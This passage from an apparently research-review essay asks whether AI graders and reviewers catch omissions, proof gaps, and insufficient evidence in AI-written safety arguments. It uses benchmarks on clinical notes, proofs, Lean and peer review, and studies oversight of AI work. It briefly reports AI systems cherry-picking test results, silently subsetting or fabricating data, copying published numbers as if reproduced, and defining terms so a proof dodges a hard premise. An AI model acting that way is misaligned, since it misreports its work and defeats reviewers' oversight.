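It is less clear whether people are also worse at spotting omissions than other errors. Fox and colleagues did not have people review their notes, but they collected figures from other work. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, and the physicians who reviewed them caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. Fox and colleagues take this as a sign that people don't share the models' weakness at spotting omissions.

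I'm not convinced, because the physicians did not have the source document and often could not directly check whether a stated fact was right. The AI reviewers had the full transcript, which makes an altered dose much easier to catch. People might show the same gap if they had the transcript too.

Other figures suggest that people can find more omissions when the task is easier. Clinicians who had the source document found 50% of omissions (Bedi and colleagues, 2026). Radiologists found between 42% and 92% of missing words in reports, with an average of 62% (Shen and colleagues, 2026), but a missing word often leaves a visibly broken sentence. These rates are all higher than the 25% to 37% of planted omissions that the two better AI methods found, but the tasks were too different to show that people are better reviewers.

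### From clinical notes to safety arguments

These results are most relevant to omitted considerations. They are also somewhat relevant to hidden premises, because the reviewer again has to think of something the author didn't write.

We can infer much less from these findings about bare claims, where the evidence is absent but the claim is on the page. A reviewer can ask what supports each claim, which is already a specific question of the kind that helped with clinical notes. The high scores on added and altered facts also do not show that AI reviewers can recognise insufficient evidence. In the clinical test, an altered fact contradicted the transcript, whereas a reviewer given a validation study of the wrong model has no contradiction to find and must judge whether the study supports the conclusion.

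The main weakness of the analogy is that the transcript contains every fact the researchers expected to find in the note, so a model could build a nearly complete list of what the note should include just by reading it. A safety argument has no such source. Hazard logs, incident reports and earlier safety cases can supply some of the list, but they mostly cover problems that people have already found. If the medical chatbot gives worse advice in long conversations and nobody has tested for it, no document contains that fact, and the reviewer has to think of the possibility unaided. The clinical detection rates are therefore probably higher than reviewers would achieve for considerations omitted from a safety argument.

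Some omissions in safety arguments may still be easier to spot than the clinical ones, which were single facts among dozens, many of them minor. A safety argument's author might leave out an entire class of hazard that any experienced engineer would expect to see. Neither Fox and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested omissions that large.

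## Do AI graders notice missing steps in proofs?

Every step in a mathematical proof is supposed to follow from the problem's assumptions, earlier steps or known theorems. Whether it does is a matter of logic and has a right answer, whereas two good engineers can disagree, without either making a mistake, about whether 2,000 test questions are enough for a safety case. Researchers who test AI graders on proofs therefore have a more reliable answer key than anyone has for safety cases.

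A gap in a proof is usually an unstated premise. It should be easier to find than an omission from a clinical note, because the grader can go through the proof and check what each step depends on.

This test is imperfect because mathematicians leave out some steps on purpose. A proof for specialists can skip an argument that a student would have to give, so a grader has to judge which omissions are acceptable. Researchers can avoid this problem by requiring authors to cite every premise they use.

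### The missing rule

*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 900 logic puzzles, each with a numbered list of facts and rules and a conclusion to prove. Models had to write out proofs and cite the facts, rules and earlier steps behind each new step. A step is valid only if it follows from the items it cites.

In one puzzle, Rule 5 is, in shorthand, "if Operational and Dispensers, then Controlled". A correct solution cites Operational, Dispensers and Rule 5, and concludes Controlled. A solution by the model QwQ-32B draws the same conclusion from Operational and Dispensers alone. The conclusion doesn't follow without the rule, but the AI graders passed the step.

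Wu and colleagues think that the graders supplied the rule themselves, either from the puzzle's list or from their own sense of what is plausible. The difference matters because a grader that took Rule 5 from the list was repairing a sound argument whose author had forgotten to cite the rule, while a grader that found the step plausible might have passed it even if the puzzle had no Rule 5. The example doesn't show which happened, but researchers could find out by deleting the rule from the list and asking the graders again.

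The same habit would be harmful in a safety review. The medical chatbot's safety case claims that the automatic grader is accurate because it did well on another model's answers. The missing rule is that a grader accurate on one model's answers is also accurate on another's. This rule sounds reasonable, and a reviewer who silently supplies it will pass the step without asking anyone to test the rule.

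Wu and colleagues compared AI graders with a method that uses a logic solver, Prover9. A language model translates each step and its cited premises into formal logic, and Prover9 checks whether the step follows. Four of the paper's co-authors judged the proofs by hand, and the table shows how often each method agreed with them.

| Method | Agreement on single steps | Agreement on whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
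| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp grades | 77% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp grades, with reasoning on | 87% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Pro grades | 86% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash translates, solver decides | 98% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp translates, solver decides | 99% | 95% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did far better as a translator than as a grader, even though it had reference solutions only when grading. The solver uses only the premises it receives, regardless of what seems plausible. The translator could still hide a gap by adding Rule 5 to those premises. The prompt is meant to prevent this by asking for the premises that the step explicitly uses, and the 95% agreement suggests that the translator seldom added the rule.

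These figures don't show how many gaps the AI graders missed, because graders also rejected valid steps. For example, when grading alone, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rejected a step of the form "A or B is true; if A, then C; if B, then C; therefore C". This step is valid, but it packs several inferences into one line.

AI authors leave many gaps in their proofs. When a proof failed, it was usually because a step didn't follow or because its cited premises were incomplete. Wu and colleagues suspect that models invented a derivation when they couldn't find a real one. Gemini 3 Pro's proofs were valid 90% of the time, compared with 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 10% for GPT-5.1.

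### University mathematics

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on ordinary mathematical writing, where authors don't cite everything. Five models attempted 272 problems from late undergraduate and early graduate courses, producing more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours scoring the proofs from 0 to 1. Two experts worked on each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Seven AI models then graded the same proofs, using marking guides that the experts had revised.

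A score of 0.9 or more counts as a pass. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. In the table, a proof counts as flawed if the experts failed it, and as flagged if the AI grader failed it.

| AI grader | Proofs passed | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 62.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 60.4% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 25.2% | about 2% |

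(The two approximate figures follow from the published pass rates and detection rates.)

GPT-5.2 Pro had the best detection rate of the seven graders, but it still passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed. These made up about one in six of the proofs it passed. The proofs the experts failed contain every kind of mistake, from false formulas to blank answers, so its 62% detection rate doesn't measure how often it notices missing steps in particular.

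A stricter marking guide, which penalised proofs for using advanced theorems without deriving them, raised GPT-5.2 Pro's detection rate to 65.6% but also raised its false-alarm rate to 11.0%. The comparison is a little unfair to the model because the experts had used a more permissive guide. A proof that relied on an advanced theorem could pass under their guide but deserve to fail under the stricter one.

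The graders were lenient in some fields and strict in others. In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 higher than the experts' on average. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave scores about 0.15 lower than the experts'. Gonzalez and colleagues think these scores were lower because specialists accept certain unstated steps in standard calculations, while the models took off points for leaving them out. A grader can therefore penalize harmless omissions in one field and overlook serious ones in another, so making it stricter or more lenient overall won't fix both problems.

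### An assumption that five models left out

One of the problems concerned the dual of a plane graph. A plane graph is a set of points joined by lines that don't cross, and the lines divide the page into regions. Its dual has one new point in each region, including the one outside, and one new line across each old line, joining the new points on either side.

The dual is supposed to have as many regions as the original graph had points, but this is guaranteed only if the original is connected, or all in one piece. A triangle has 3 points and its dual has 3 regions, but two separate triangles have 6 points and their dual has only 5 regions.

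The problem was about plane graphs in general, so the five models had to notice that connectedness was needed, and none did. The human expert gave all five proofs 0.5, with the same comment on each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a grader, gave one of them 0.9. It called the construction mathematically sound and didn't mention the missing assumption.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote one of the five proofs, so it had overlooked the same assumption in its own work. Models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek wrote the other four, so using a reviewer from a different company might not have helped.

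Gonzalez and colleagues checked whether graders favour proofs by models from their own family, and found an effect of at most 0.03 points. This suggests little favouritism, but the check only compares how graders score their own family's proofs with how they score others. If every model overlooks connectedness, graders will be equally lenient with every model's proofs, and the comparison will show no difference.

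### Noticing a flaw and scoring it

Some of the leniency comes from how the models turn their findings into scores. One problem required a function that belongs to one class of functions and to no other class of the same kind. GPT-5.2 Pro correctly explained that a proposed function failed for a range of these classes and that the author's suggested adjustment couldn't fix it. It still gave the proof half marks for partial progress.

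When a model timed out and returned only the problem and an error message, the experts gave 0, while GPT-5.2 Pro sometimes gave 0.25 or 0.5. It acknowledged that there was no mathematical argument but gave credit for including the problem and formatting it properly.

Gonzalez and colleagues also let graders write a critique before or after scoring. The critiques often identified substantial flaws in proofs that the same grader passed or scored too highly. This is encouraging for safety reviews, where people can read the objections and ignore the score. Reading the comments would not have helped with the graph problem, because Sonnet 4.5's published comments contain no objection about connectedness.

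### Olympiad proofs with planted errors

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested newer graders on proofs with known flaws. They planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, choosing errors that should lower the grade by a certain number of points. Two experts checked the resulting 48 solutions and graded them from 0 to 7. Of the 71 planted errors, 33 were logical gaps or incomplete justifications. The others included misapplied theorems, misunderstandings of the problem and calculation errors.

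Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of the kappa that Yu and colleagues used for assurance cases. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a grade that is off by four points counts 16 times as much as a grade that is off by one.

The two experts scored 0.76 out of 1. None of the 20 models matched them, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. When the models graded each proof once, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best with an average of 0.63, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 with 0.61 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 0.59. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.51 and gave about 1.2 points too many on average. GPT-4o, one of the models that reviewed assurance cases in the earlier study, scored 0.06. With only 48 proofs, small differences between models mean little, but the gap between GPT-4o and the top models is too large to dismiss.

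Without the reference solution and marking scheme, the best score was 0.53. The grader had to work out what a complete proof would need as well as check the one it was given. This is closer to a safety review, because nobody has a correct version of a new safety argument to give the reviewer.

Asking a model 16 times and taking its most common grade helped only slightly. Ospanov and colleagues did better by having a model write an argument for each of the eight possible grades and then pick the fairest. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from about 0.45 to 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B's from about 0.33 to 0.57. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached only 0.66, no higher than with a good prompt and repeated grading. The method also needs a reference solution, so safety reviewers can't yet use it where they would want to.

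The researchers also had a language model write a larger set of flawed proofs. Training two smaller models on these proofs brought their grades closer to the experts', but both models still performed far below the experts.

Other results are more favourable to AI graders. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, report that earlier studies found very high agreement between AI graders and people, along with systematic biases. To collect correct proofs for their own work, they had GPT-OSS-120B check each solution twice. It first compared the final answer with the known one, then checked that every step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. The two checks together were 93.5% accurate on 200 randomly chosen solutions.

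That figure may be too high. Petrov and colleagues measured accuracy against the verdicts of another model, GPT-5.4, and settled disagreements by hand. If both models had filled in the same missing step, they would have agreed, and the comparison would have counted the proof as correctly graded. Knowing the final answer also makes grading proofs much easier, since many bad proofs can be rejected for a wrong answer before anyone reads them, whereas a safety argument has no final answer to check.

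Newer models have since replaced most of these graders, and figures in the olympiad study ranged from 0.01 to 0.63 depending on the model. These graders' results are therefore a poor guide to how many gaps today's best models would miss. Newer models could still fill in plausible premises that a proof leaves out, though, because a more knowledgeable grader can supply more of them.

### What a proof assistant can settle

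For some purposes, a proof assistant such as Lean can replace a grader that fills in missing steps. Proof assistants check proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a small program called the kernel never fills in missing steps, and it accepts a proof only if the proof establishes its statement. An author who can't prove something can write "sorry" in place of the proof, but Lean then records that the theorem depends on an unproved assumption. This record is similar to the hollow diamond that marks undeveloped claims in a safety case, but Lean adds it automatically.

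A proof that the kernel accepts therefore has no missing steps. A reviewer still has to check the statement, including its definitions and assumptions, because the kernel can't confirm that it is the one the author meant to prove. Gonzalez and colleagues decided against using Lean for their university problems partly for this reason. A model might prove something weaker than the original problem, or slightly different from it, and an expert would still have to spot the mismatch.

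Translations of mathematical statements into formal language often don't match the originals. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 graduate-level statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the 227 translations as well formed, but only 57.7% of the 227 were faithful to the original. So about a third of the translations Lean accepted had a different meaning from the original.

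A statement can even be provable because nothing meets its conditions. Che and colleagues' examples include a theorem about whole numbers that are less than 3 and greater than 5. No such numbers exist, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about them. Someone who reads only the conclusion and sees that Lean has verified it could easily be misled.

Their tool, ProofPatch, helps reviewers find problems like this by changing a statement and checking what happens. To test for contradictory assumptions, it replaces the conclusion with a false statement. If the theorem can still be proved, the assumptions contradict one another.

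It can also remove an assumption to find out whether the theorem needs it. One example is a function that moves a number into the range between a lower and an upper limit. One theorem states that the result never exceeds the upper limit, provided that the lower limit is no greater than the upper one. When the reviewer removes that condition, the tool finds a counterexample. With a lower limit of 1 and an upper limit of 0, the function returns 1 for an input of 1, which is above the upper limit, so the condition is necessary. In a companion theorem about the lower limit, the same condition is unnecessary because the original proof works without it.

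Among 1,527 statements that people had already labelled, 88% to 96% of those flagged by this sort of evidence were unfaithful. These percentages are the share of flags that were correct, not the share of unfaithful statements that the tool caught. A statement can have consistent, necessary assumptions and still be about the wrong thing.

Approval of a statement can also go out of date. Suppose someone rewrites the function in the example so that it behaves differently when the limits are the wrong way round. Every proof in Che and colleagues' example file still works, and the text of the theorems hasn't changed, but several theorems now refer to a different function from the one the reviewer approved. ProofPatch traces these dependencies and flags the affected theorems for a new review. Che and colleagues simulated 12,898 review decisions across successive versions of Lean's mathematics library,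 and the tool flagged 118 for a new review. Methods that compared only the text either missed at least 38 of these or flagged at least 13 times as many.

The same could happen in a safety case. If a company changes its definition of a dangerous answer after reviewers have approved the claims that use it, the reviewers may need to check those claims again, even if the wording of the claims hasn't changed.

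### Who chooses what to check

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) ranks verification methods by where the standard comes from and what a pass guarantees. At the bottom, the standard comes from a language model itself, and a pass guarantees nothing. Checks against independent facts, such as a measurement or the result of running a program, rank in the middle. They can show that a proposed answer is correct but not that the list of answers is complete. For example, substituting 2 into x² = 4 confirms that 2 is a solution but does not reveal −2. Formal systems rank near the top because they can prove that the list is complete when the question is fully specified.

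Parts of the same method can belong at opposite ends of the scale. In one system that Yin reviewed, Lean's kernel checks each step of a model's reasoning, which puts it near the top, but a language model writes the formal statements, which belong at the bottom.

Yin ranks the verdict of a second language model at the bottom too, because two models may make the same mistakes. The five proofs that left out connectedness show that this concern is real. But a verdict can be useful evidence without being a guarantee. GPT-5.2 Pro was about seven times as likely to fail a flawed university proof as a sound one.

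Yin also argues that claims about the open world can't rank above the middle of the scale, because nobody can formally specify everything that might matter. For example, a company can prove that a program never divides by zero, but not that patients will describe their symptoms clearly. Yin's paper is mainly conceptual, and this conclusion doesn't depend on its small case studies.

### A formal safety argument for the chatbot

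Formal checking could still help with the medical chatbot's safety case. Suppose the company wants to prove that, on average, fewer than 5 dangerous answers a day will reach patients, who ask 100,000 questions a day. In the test results, the top of the confidence interval for the rate of dangerous answers is 0.44%, which would be 440 a day. If the filter stops at least 99% of them, at most 4.4 a day get through.

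A human or AI reviewer might well accept this. Lean would reject it, because the 0.44% applies to test questions and the conclusion is about patients' questions. To complete the proof, the author would have to add the assumptions that patients' questions lead to dangerous answers no more often than the test questions do, and that the 99% applies to the dangerous answers this chatbot gives to patients.

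Lean would turn hidden premises into explicit claims without proof, which a program can list and a person can question. This would help because AI graders tend to fill in hidden premises themselves. Lean would not make either assumption more likely to be true.

The gain depends on the definitions, and an author can remove a difficult premise from the proof by choosing them badly. If the formal version defines a dangerous answer as one that the automatic grader flags, the proof no longer needs the claim that the grader is accurate. Lean will accept the proof, but the company will have proved a claim about which answers the grader flags, not which answers are dangerous. An AI author could do this without intending to deceive, simply because it makes the proof easier.

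Yin describes a similar failure in a system where a language model chose what to send to a checker. The checker had passed all 42 of its own tests, but the model gave it the wrong subproblems. A company that lets the same AI write both the safety argument and its formal version runs this risk, so someone else should compare the formal definitions with the original claims.

Checking the proof in Lean would also not reveal omitted considerations. If the definitions cover only single questions, the theorem can be true, and Lean would accept its proof, even if the chatbot gives worse advice in long conversations. A proof cannot replace the evidence behind an assumption either. Someone still has to collect patients' questions and compare them with the test questions to see whether they are similar.

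## Can AI reviewers tell whether the cited evidence is enough?

A claim with a citation can pass every check for missing support, so the reviewer also has to judge how much the cited evidence shows. In the medical chatbot's safety case, the evidence cited for the automatic grader's accuracy is a validation study that used another model's answers. That study doesn't establish that the grader is accurate, but it doesn't refute the claim either.

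### Supports, contradicts or not enough to decide

Researchers usually test this kind of judgement by giving a model a claim and a piece of evidence and asking whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it, or isn't enough to decide. When the evidence in a safety argument is insufficient, a reviewer that avoids the third answer will either approve the grader claim because the study is on the right subject or reject it as false. Either way, the company won't learn from the review that it needs to run another study.

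Models may need to be told that evidence that doesn't mention a claim doesn't refute it. The fact-checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) includes this rule because, without it, a model tends to confuse unmentioned claims with refuted ones.

High scores on these tests can also mislead. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona, 2025) tested whether models that reason well about mathematics and code also do well on scientific argument. In one task, a model had to say whether a sentence supported a claim, contradicted it or did neither. OpenAI's o3 was right 99% of the time, but "neither" was the correct answer for 98% of the pairs, so a model that always gave that answer would have scored 98%. o3's F1 score, which gives much more weight to mistakes on the rare labels, was 49.8 out of 100. In another task, every sentence was relevant and the model only had to choose between support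 and contradiction. On that task, o3 was right 86% of the time. It could usually tell whether a relevant sentence supported or contradicted a claim, but neither task shows whether it could tell if the sentence was enough to settle the claim.

A more direct test is to remove the relevant evidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave four models 300 claims from fact-checking organisations, along with passages written for other claims. The models should have given no verdict, but they gave one on 7% to 14% of the claims, depending on the set-up. Some of these verdicts may have been right, because the models may have learned the facts in training. In a safety review, such a verdict would still be a mistake, because the reviewer has to judge whether the case's own evidence establishes the claim.

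When Pavlíček and colleagues put the real evidence back, a model with 27 billion parameters declined to judge claims far more often than a smaller model from the same family. Its caution left it with fewer correct answers, 156 compared with the smaller model's 186, and it was no more accurate on the claims it did judge.

The material also affects how often models use the third label. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that language models overused it on scientific and informal texts. On the dataset that Pavlíček and colleagues used, no language model scored above 0.23 out of 1 on that label, while a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.26. The paper attributes most of the failures it examined to problems with the human labels, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

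The third label, "not enough", covers cases as different as a passage about another subject and a good study of the wrong model. The first is much easier to reject. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026) describes a competition that splits the label into three: the claim overstates what the source establishes, the source is on topic but lacks the evidence, or the source is irrelevant. The grader claim is an overstatement because it extends a result about one model to another.

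AI authors seem to produce many citations that only partly support their claims. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models could back up clinical claims with exact quotations. The quotations fully supported between 33.8% and 79.0% of the claims, depending on the model. Most of the rest had partial support, and quotations that gave no support were rare. In some cases the model wrote "must" where the source said "should", or turned a finding about patients with diabetes into a claim about all patients.

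### Checking claims against a whole paper

A safety reviewer usually has to find the relevant passage as well as judge it. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on this, using 800 claims that human peer reviewers had made about AI papers. The models had to decide whether the paper supported each claim fully, partly or not at all, or whether it couldn't settle the claim.

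Two people labelled 300 of the claims by hand. The best model, Qwen3-8B, matched their labels 37.7% of the time when it had the whole paper. Always answering "partially supported" would have scored 35.7%.

This result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the labels reflect how the papers' authors replied to the reviewers, and the models never saw those replies. An author might concede a point out of politeness, or answer it with facts that aren't in the paper. For 175 of the 800 claims, labels based on the replies agreed with separate labels based on the paper. On those claims, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 53.6% of the time, compared with 34% for always giving the most common label.

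The benchmark shows false alarms more clearly, because it also includes 500 claims taken directly from the papers, all of which the papers support. Given the whole paper, o4-mini failed to recognise 13.4% of these claims as supported, compared with 1.2% when given only the paragraph containing the evidence.

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues read 150 errors of this type, made by all five models while working from retrieved passages. In 55%, the model had found the right passage but marked the claim down because the passage didn't repeat some detail, such as an exact count. In another 36%, the search didn't retrieve the right passage. A safety engineer who received such a review would have to dismiss many trivial objections to find the serious ones.

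Weighing evidence also seems to be harder for models than recognising a missing step. Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), in *ArgBench*, collected 46 tasks on argument and tested 11 models. They published separate scores for three of the models on two relevant tasks:

| Task | Range of F1 scores |
|---|---|
| Choose which of two unstated premises makes an argument work | 0.55 to 0.91 |
| Choose the better of two pieces of evidence | 0.35 to 0.66 |

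Random guessing would score about 0.5 on either task. The range for each task covers three ways of prompting. Mistral-22B answered "better" in 89% of its comparisons, whichever argument came first. Judging the quality of arguments was the hardest of the five skills in the benchmark, and larger models had the smallest advantage on it. All 11 models are now old, so the scores are more useful for comparing tasks than for estimating what current models can do. The first task is also much easier than finding a hidden premise in a safety case, where the reviewer isn't given two candidates to choose from.

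### When the reviewer already has the answer

A reviewer that believes a conclusion may read the argument for it less critically. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* with 237 solutions to 79 difficult physics questions. Three AI models wrote the solutions in numbered steps, and physicists and other AI models helped identify the first false step in each flawed one. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a false step.

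Eight AI reviewers checked the solutions, first without the correct answer and then with it. The prompt with the answer also included a warning that a correct answer doesn't imply sound reasoning. The reviewers' balanced accuracy rose from 64% to 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed.

Almost all of the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the detection rate rose by 30 percentage points. For the 24 solutions with a right answer and a hidden error, the rate fell by 8 points, though this could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3).

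A reviewer that has the correct answer can catch a wrong one without reading any of the physics. A program that only compared final answers would catch 83 of the 107 flawed solutions (78%) and raise no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy would be 89%, higher than the average AI reviewer's, but it would miss every flawed solution that reached the correct answer.

Yeadon and colleagues then took 82 of the solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the reviewers that each wrong answer was known to be correct. The reviewers flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these solutions than when they had the true answer, and 39 points fewer than when they had no answer. Better reviewers were also misled. Fable 5, the most accurate reviewer without an answer, flagged 83% of these solutions when it had no answer and 19% when it was told the wrong answers were correct.

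False answers also led reviewers to pass solutions whose errors they had already located. In 177 cases, a reviewer working without an answer had correctly identified the first wrong step. When a false answer confirmed those solutions, reviewers passed 98 of them. Reviewers also flagged many more sound solutions when a false answer contradicted the solution, and in 83% of the new flags they blamed a particular step in the middle of the reasoning.

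Trusting a reliable answer is reasonable, because a solution with the right answer is less likely to contain an error. It becomes a problem when someone treats the review as separate evidence. Suppose a company is already confident that its chatbot is safe and says so in the instructions to an AI reviewer. If the reviewer approves the safety argument partly because of that statement, the company will count its own confidence twice.

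A safety argument can have a true conclusion and poor evidence, as METR found with Anthropic's report on automated research. The 24 physics solutions similarly combine correct answers with hidden errors, but they are a limited guide to safety reviews. Only two of them had an error in reasoning that the answer depended on, and Yeadon and colleagues did not count plausible but unsupported claims as errors. The reviewers were also told explicitly that an answer was correct, which may influence them more than a belief they formed during training.

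An official record can have a similar effect just by leaving something out. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked models to check answers that cited technical standards for the internet. Some cited a standard that a newer one had replaced, and the models could work out that it was outdated from the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. In some runs, the models also received a line from a register. For 24 of the outdated standards, the researchers had removed the replacement from that register, so the old standard appeared to be in force.

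| Reviewer | Outdated citations caught without the register | Caught with the incomplete register |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Detection also fell when the register contained only the true statement that it had no replacement on record. For the first three models, a warning that the register was incomplete restored most of the lost detections but also brought back false alarms. In a safety review, the register might be a hazard log. If the chatbot's log has no entry on long conversations, an AI reviewer may take this as a sign that they are safe, even if it would have questioned their safety without the log.

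### Style, status and citations

Details unrelated to the evidence can sway AI reviewers. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o and a Gemini model compared answers labelled by origin. They tended to choose answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as an ordinary person's, and to choose either over answers labelled as coming from an unknown source. They also chose answers dated 2025 more often than answers dated 1950. The size of the effect varied a lot. On one dataset, swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 4%.

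*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that both people and language models tend to favour longer answers. The evidence on confident tone is less specific. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing a paper's rhetoric, but not its content, changed its scores from AI reviewers. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes another experiment, in which AI evaluations became more favourable after researchers rewrote only the authors' explanations on a checklist accompanying the paper.

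*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about images. An ordinary, plausible explanation shifted their judgements about as much as deliberate persuasion did. This is worrying for AI-written safety cases because a model can write a plausible explanation for every claim, including the weak ones.

Citations give the reviewer something to check, so they are harder to dismiss as a matter of style. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of legal research reports, separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether the author describes it accurately, and whether it supports the particular claim. The chatbot's validation study exists but doesn't support the claim it is cited for.

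Software can't reliably tell even whether a cited source exists. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automated check agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample. It couldn't distinguish a source that didn't exist from one missing from its databases, and it couldn't judge whether a real source supported the claim. The researchers sent only the doubtful citations to a language model with web search, skipping those the check had confirmed as real, and they report that this shortcut failed on their data.

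Language models can judge whether a source supports a claim, but they don't always agree with each other. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that the measured share of unsupported citations depends on which model does the checking. A company that reports "4% of our citations are unsupported" should say which reviewer produced the figure and how that reviewer compares with human experts.

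### AI peer review of flawed papers

Scientific papers resemble safety cases more than single claims do, because a reviewer has to decide which of many premises deserve attention. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and others by deleting it. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93.

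All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the details of the study's advance registration and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported the one that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about these omissions.

GPT-5.5's 71 catches were among 512 comments on the ten papers. On average, it made about 51 comments per paper, and about 7 of them matched a planted error. Many of the others may have been correct, since the original papers had flaws of their own. Litvak did not check those comments, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. A language model decided which comments matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions.

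Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, reached a more pessimistic result. They altered papers so that the results, interpretations and claims no longer fitted together. These flaws had no significant effect on the reviews that a range of AI systems wrote. The two findings may be compatible, because Litvak gave credit for any comment that identified the error, and one good comment among fifty might barely change the overall review.

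Reviewers can also notice a problem and then disregard it. In *BadScientist* (2025), AI reviewers often raised concerns about the integrity of fabricated papers but still recommended accepting them. Similarly, some of the AI graders of university proofs described a serious flaw and then gave a passing score.

Scientists sometimes rate AI reviews highly. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. An agent based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of quality, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers also raised issues that no human reviewer had raised. Like the ratings of assurance-case reviews, these scores give little information about what the reviews missed.

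Missing controls are a common reason why experiments fail to establish their conclusions, but it is difficult to test whether AI reviewers notice them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measures whether reviewers catch unsupported citations, mathematical errors and inconsistencies. It leaves out missing controls and the adequacy of experiments because these generally lack a clear right answer. Testers can easily plant a wrong number in a paper, but experts may disagree about whether a study needed another control group. Tests of AI reviewers therefore tend to cover the defects that are easiest to mark, and a reviewer that does well on them may still be poor at judging whether evidence is sufficient.

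### Opening the sources and the data

Some evidence is insufficient for reasons that don't appear in the text. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two AI systems that run experiments and write papers on their own. When choosing which experiments to report, both systems favoured those that did well on the test data, even if the earlier validation results were weak. This makes a method look better than it is, because some of the best test results are due to luck. Both also sometimes used only part of a dataset, or made up their own, without mentioning it in the paper.

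Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to detect failures of this kind. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports later figures of 53.7% and 81.5% from the same research, on a balanced set of cases where guessing would score 50%, so the model did little better than guessing when it saw only the paper.

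People benefit from this access too. In *FARS* (2026), human reviewers who compared AI-written papers with the code, logs and raw results behind them found numbers that nobody could trace to an experiment and code that didn't do what the paper described. Someone reading only the papers would probably have missed both problems.

Giving a reviewer access to the evidence doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will use it. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing* reports that when AI agents tried to reproduce published results with some of the materials missing, they sometimes returned the numbers printed in the paper. A safety reviewer that did this would appear to have confirmed a result independently when it had only copied it. The company can check the reviewer's logs to see which files it opened and what it ran.

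### What a reviewer could find in the grader's validation study

Suppose the chatbot's safety case cites the validation study for the claim that the automatic grader agreed with experts on 99.2% of answers. A reviewer that sees only this claim has little to object to. A reviewer that also reads the study can point out that the answers came from another model, which may make different mistakes.

The data might show a worse problem, which is that the grader misses most dangerous answers even though it almost always agrees with the experts. Suppose the experts checked 1,000 answers and found 10 dangerous ones. If the grader caught 2 of these and passed all 990 safe answers, it would agree with the experts on 992 answers, or 99.2%, but miss 80% of the dangerous ones. A grader that called every answer safe would agree with the experts 99% of the time, just as o3 could score 99% by almost always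 answering "neither".

If the grader also catches only one in five of the medical chatbot's dangerous answers, the chatbot produces about 750 of them a day before filtering, instead of 150.

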